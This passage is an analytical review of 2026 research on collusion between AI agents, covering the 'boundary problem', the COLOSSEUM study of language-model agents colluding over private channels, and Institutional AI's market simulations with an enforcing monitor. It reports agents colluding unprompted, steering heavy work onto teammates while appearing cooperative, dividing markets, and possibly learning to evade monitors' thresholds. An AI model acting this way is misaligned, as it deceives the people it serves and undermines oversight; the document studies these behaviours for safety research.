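The law distinguishes the two cases, and it is a better basis for deciding than the experimenter's personal sympathies. But Hammond and colleagues can't rely on the law alone, since they expect some harmful collusion between AI systems to be legal. Laws also differ between countries and change over time, and many countries once treated strikes as criminal conspiracies.

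People may also want agents in the same setting to cooperate on one thing and compete on another. For example, two makers of phone chargers help their customers by agreeing on the shape of a plug but harm them by agreeing on a price. So someone has to say which possible agreements they object to, rather than just label the whole market as a place for competition.

The criterion works best when one person or organisation is entitled to decide. The company with the two software systems can say that it wants a critical checker. The criterion also works when nobody wanted the agents to act together. An example is the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents joined, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The criterion works worst when the principals' interests conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation says its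 field focuses primarily on these mixed-motive settings.

The new criterion requires much less measurement than counting everybody's welfare. Nobody has to estimate how much a third baker loses when two others share an oven. But if the third baker objects and the customers don't, someone still has to decide whether the baker's objection matters.

### The boundary problem

A regulator who has decided what she wants still has to recognise collusion. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call the difficulty of distinguishing harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the "boundary problem". They define collusion as "cooperative behavior that is undesired", which is close to Hammond's wording, and look at how people have fought it in markets and public contracts.

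Many of the remedies for collusion that Idowu and colleagues collect do the opposite of what the founding paper advised. The two prisoners could sustain cooperation because they expected to meet again and each could see what the other had done. The remedies include changing agents' identities, moving agents between groups, delaying information about what others did, and limiting agents' messages. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that all of these would also make honest cooperation harder.

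Authorities can deliberately create a prisoner's dilemma among the members of a cartel. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess escapes punishment, so each has a reason to confess before the others do. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a European cartel, whose other members paid 2.93 billion euros in total. Idowu and colleagues propose similar rewards for AI agents that report collusion, although agents might learn to file false reports or take turns colluding and confessing.

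These remedies don't help a regulator identify which agreements to attack. Two agents may behave alike because they have an agreement, or because they learned from the same data and are reacting to the same events. If five shops raise the price of umbrellas on a wet morning, each may just be responding to the rain. A monitor will discourage useful coordination if it punishes every such pattern, and will miss cartels if it is too lenient.

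Idowu and colleagues suggest using a separate baseline for each field that describes how agents behave when they compete, so that a regulator could look for departures from it. This is sensible for an established market, where economists have models and years of records, but Idowu and colleagues admit that nobody may know what normal competition looks like for new uses of AI.

A baseline can also be too simple. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers penalised pricing programs for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. But a real firm may charge more than average because its product is better, and it would be penalised too. Idowu and colleagues describe their work as conceptual and didn't test their proposals. Two other groups have measured collusion in experiments, one inside teams and the other in a market.

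### Collusion inside a team

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents meant to work together on the same task. They define collusion as a coalition of agents steering the system towards results that don't fit its intended objective, while appearing to take part in the joint work. The system's designers specify this objective as a formula that scores the team's choices.

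A coalition counts as collusive if its choices reduce the team's score by at least some amount, Δ:

score without collusion − score with the coalition's choices ≥ Δ

If a team would normally score 100 but scores 88 because of choices two members made together, the loss is 12, and the two are collusive for any threshold Δ up to 12. In practice, the baseline is the score that the same kind of team achieves without collusion, since even an honest team rarely finds the best possible solution.

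They describe divided loyalty with a number, λ, between 0 and 1. An agent acts as if it were maximising this mixture:

(1 − λ) × the team's objective + λ × the coalition's hidden objective

An agent with a λ of 0 considers only the team's payoff, and one with a λ of 1 considers only the coalition's. If one choice is worth 10 to the team and 2 to the coalition, and another is worth 6 to the team and 8 to the coalition, an agent prefers the second when its λ is above 0.4. Nakamura's group calls collusion "unprompted" when the agents' instructions set λ to 0 but they behave as if it were higher.

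The researchers tested 19 models in simulated workplaces where agents had to schedule hospital patients, divide up software tasks or arrange meetings. They let two agents talk on a channel that the others couldn't see. The two had ordinary instructions in one version, while in the other the researchers told them to maximise their combined reward.

They looked for collusion in both actions and words. For actions, they calculated each agent's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice, and subtracted the coalition's average regret from the average regret of everyone else. If outsiders could have earned 3 more on average and the coalition's members only 1 more, the coalition has an advantage of 2. For words, they had another language model rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. In each test, they compared the results with those of teams that had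 no private channel.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximise their combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models where the coalition's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models where the rating of messages rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, even if nobody tells them to. The count in the first row only weakly supports this. If the channel made no difference, each model would still have about an even chance of a small rise, so 11 or more of 19 would rise about one time in three. By the same reasoning, 15 or more would rise only about one time in 100, so the evidence that telling agents to favour each other has an effect is much stronger.

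The private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy. One of their examples of an unprompted message shows the problem. An agent says which task it will take and why the task suits its skills, suggests a task for its partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. This kind of coordination could help the whole group. In a message from the other version, an agent suggests nudging the rest of the group towards the heavy work so that the pair can avoid it.

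Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then mostly chose non-collusive actions. A monitor that reads only messages would report these agents, but one that checks only results would not. The term "unwanted cooperation" doesn't specify which monitor is right, because a designer may object to the plan, the result or both.

Coalitions can also benefit without lowering the team's score. In some hospital tests, the researchers told a coalition to benefit itself without changing the total score. It did so fairly reliably when it included the agent that distributed supplies. Such a coalition isn't collusive if Δ refers to the total score, so the researchers allow other measures, such as the coalition's advantage. This is a reasonable change, but it means that the designers want a fair division as well as a high total, which the original formula didn't include.

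A formula may also fail to capture what designers want in simpler ways. In the hospital simulation, agents earn 15 points for every unit of supplies that one hospital sends to another, whether or not the second hospital needs it. Two agents who agreed to stop sending each other unneeded gloves would lower the team's score, so for a small enough Δ they would be colluding under the definition.

### Collusion in a market with rules

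Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether rules could prevent collusion, a form of cooperation that few people would defend. They simulated two firms that sell the same two products and choose how much of each to make. This is a Cournot market, meaning that the firms' output determines the price, as in the earlier price-fixing example. The firms can collude by dividing the market so that each dominates one product.

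Language models ran the firms under three conditions. In the first, they had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions included a written ban. In the third, a separate program monitored the firms' output and enforced published rules. It could issue a warning, then impose fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profits, and finally suspend a firm from the market. Firms could earn back good standing. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs, and ran each condition 90 times.

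They measured collusion by how far the market departed from what independent, competing firms would do. One measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. If two firms have half the market each, the HHI is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If one has 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The other measure is how far each firm specialises in one product. The two measures together place each run in one of five tiers, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

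| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made hardly any difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents reached a higher tier with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforced rules, however, lowered the average tier for all six pairings of models. So deciding what is wanted and telling the agents isn't enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that self-interested agents will comply if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty at least equals the gain from colluding. In the price-fixing example, each firm gains 2 per round by colluding, so if a monitor catches collusion a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least 8.

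The result is strong for what the researchers measured, but the tiers measure concentration and specialisation, which were also among the signs the monitor checked for. Agents that learned to avoid fines would therefore get better scores even if they found another way to collude. For example, if both firms cut their output of every product by a quarter, as the two firms in the price-fixing example did, prices would rise but market shares and specialisation would stay the same, so the tier would be 0.

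The measure can also find collusion where customers benefit. The study builds on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, the 2024 experiment on dividing markets. In that game, each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and a product's price is 100 minus half the number of units made. Here is how competition compares with the division that agents often settled on, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give as roughly 80 units and 5:

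| | Units of its cheaper product | Units of the other product | Price | Each firm's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Divided market | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |

The second row counts as severe collusion under the thresholds in *Institutional AI* because each firm specialises far more than a competing firm would. Yet customers pay less than they would under competition, and the firms earn almost the same as they would under competition. It isn't even cooperation by the 2020 definition, since neither firm has gained. One could still object to it, for example because a firm that dominates a product may raise the price later, but that is an objection to a risk of collusion. The severe rating doesn't show that any collusion has taken place.

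Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise that agents may learn to get around fixed thresholds and that a two-firm market is very simple. Their study shows that enforcement can push agents towards a chosen baseline, but not whether that baseline describes what people want, which is the boundary problem again.

### Did other researchers adopt the three categories?

Idowu and colleagues adopt the classification directly and describe collusion as one of three core failures, alongside miscoordination and conflict. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeat the three failures and distinguish them from the seven risk factors.

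*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 safety tests for AI agents and sorts the risks into ten categories, one of which is multi-agent risk. It cites the seven risk factors in Hammond's report, but borrows only part of the report's definition. Its own list of multi-agent risks includes collusion, miscoordination, cascading failures, information leaks and harmful behaviour that emerges from a group, with no separate entry for conflict. It describes coordination failures as agents working "at cross-purposes", which could apply whether or not the agents share a goal, so the list loses the distinction between miscoordination and conflict.

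Li and colleagues also describe collusion differently, as agents coordinating to get around safety constraints that apply to each agent individually. This suits their subject, but it would not cover price-fixing by agents that are under no safety constraint. Nakamura and colleagues cite Hammond's report and list conflict, miscoordination and collusion alongside network effects, which Hammond's group had classed as a cause of failures rather than a type of failure.

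Some researchers sort failures by a different principle. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention a classification by Cemri and colleagues (2025), who examined more than 1,600 records of language-model agents at work and found fourteen kinds of failure. They sorted these into three groups: faults in a system's specification and design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of finished work. These groups may be more useful to an engineer fixing a broken system, because they show which part needs repair and she can use them without first deciding whether she wants the agents to cooperate.

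The term "collusion" has probably spread most easily because it names an existing concern among safety researchers, that AI systems meant to check each other might work together instead. "Conflict" is harder to adopt because Hammond uses it to cover two prisoners who testify against each other, two countries at war, and fishermen who empty a lake. Researchers who study only one of these usually have a more specific word for it.
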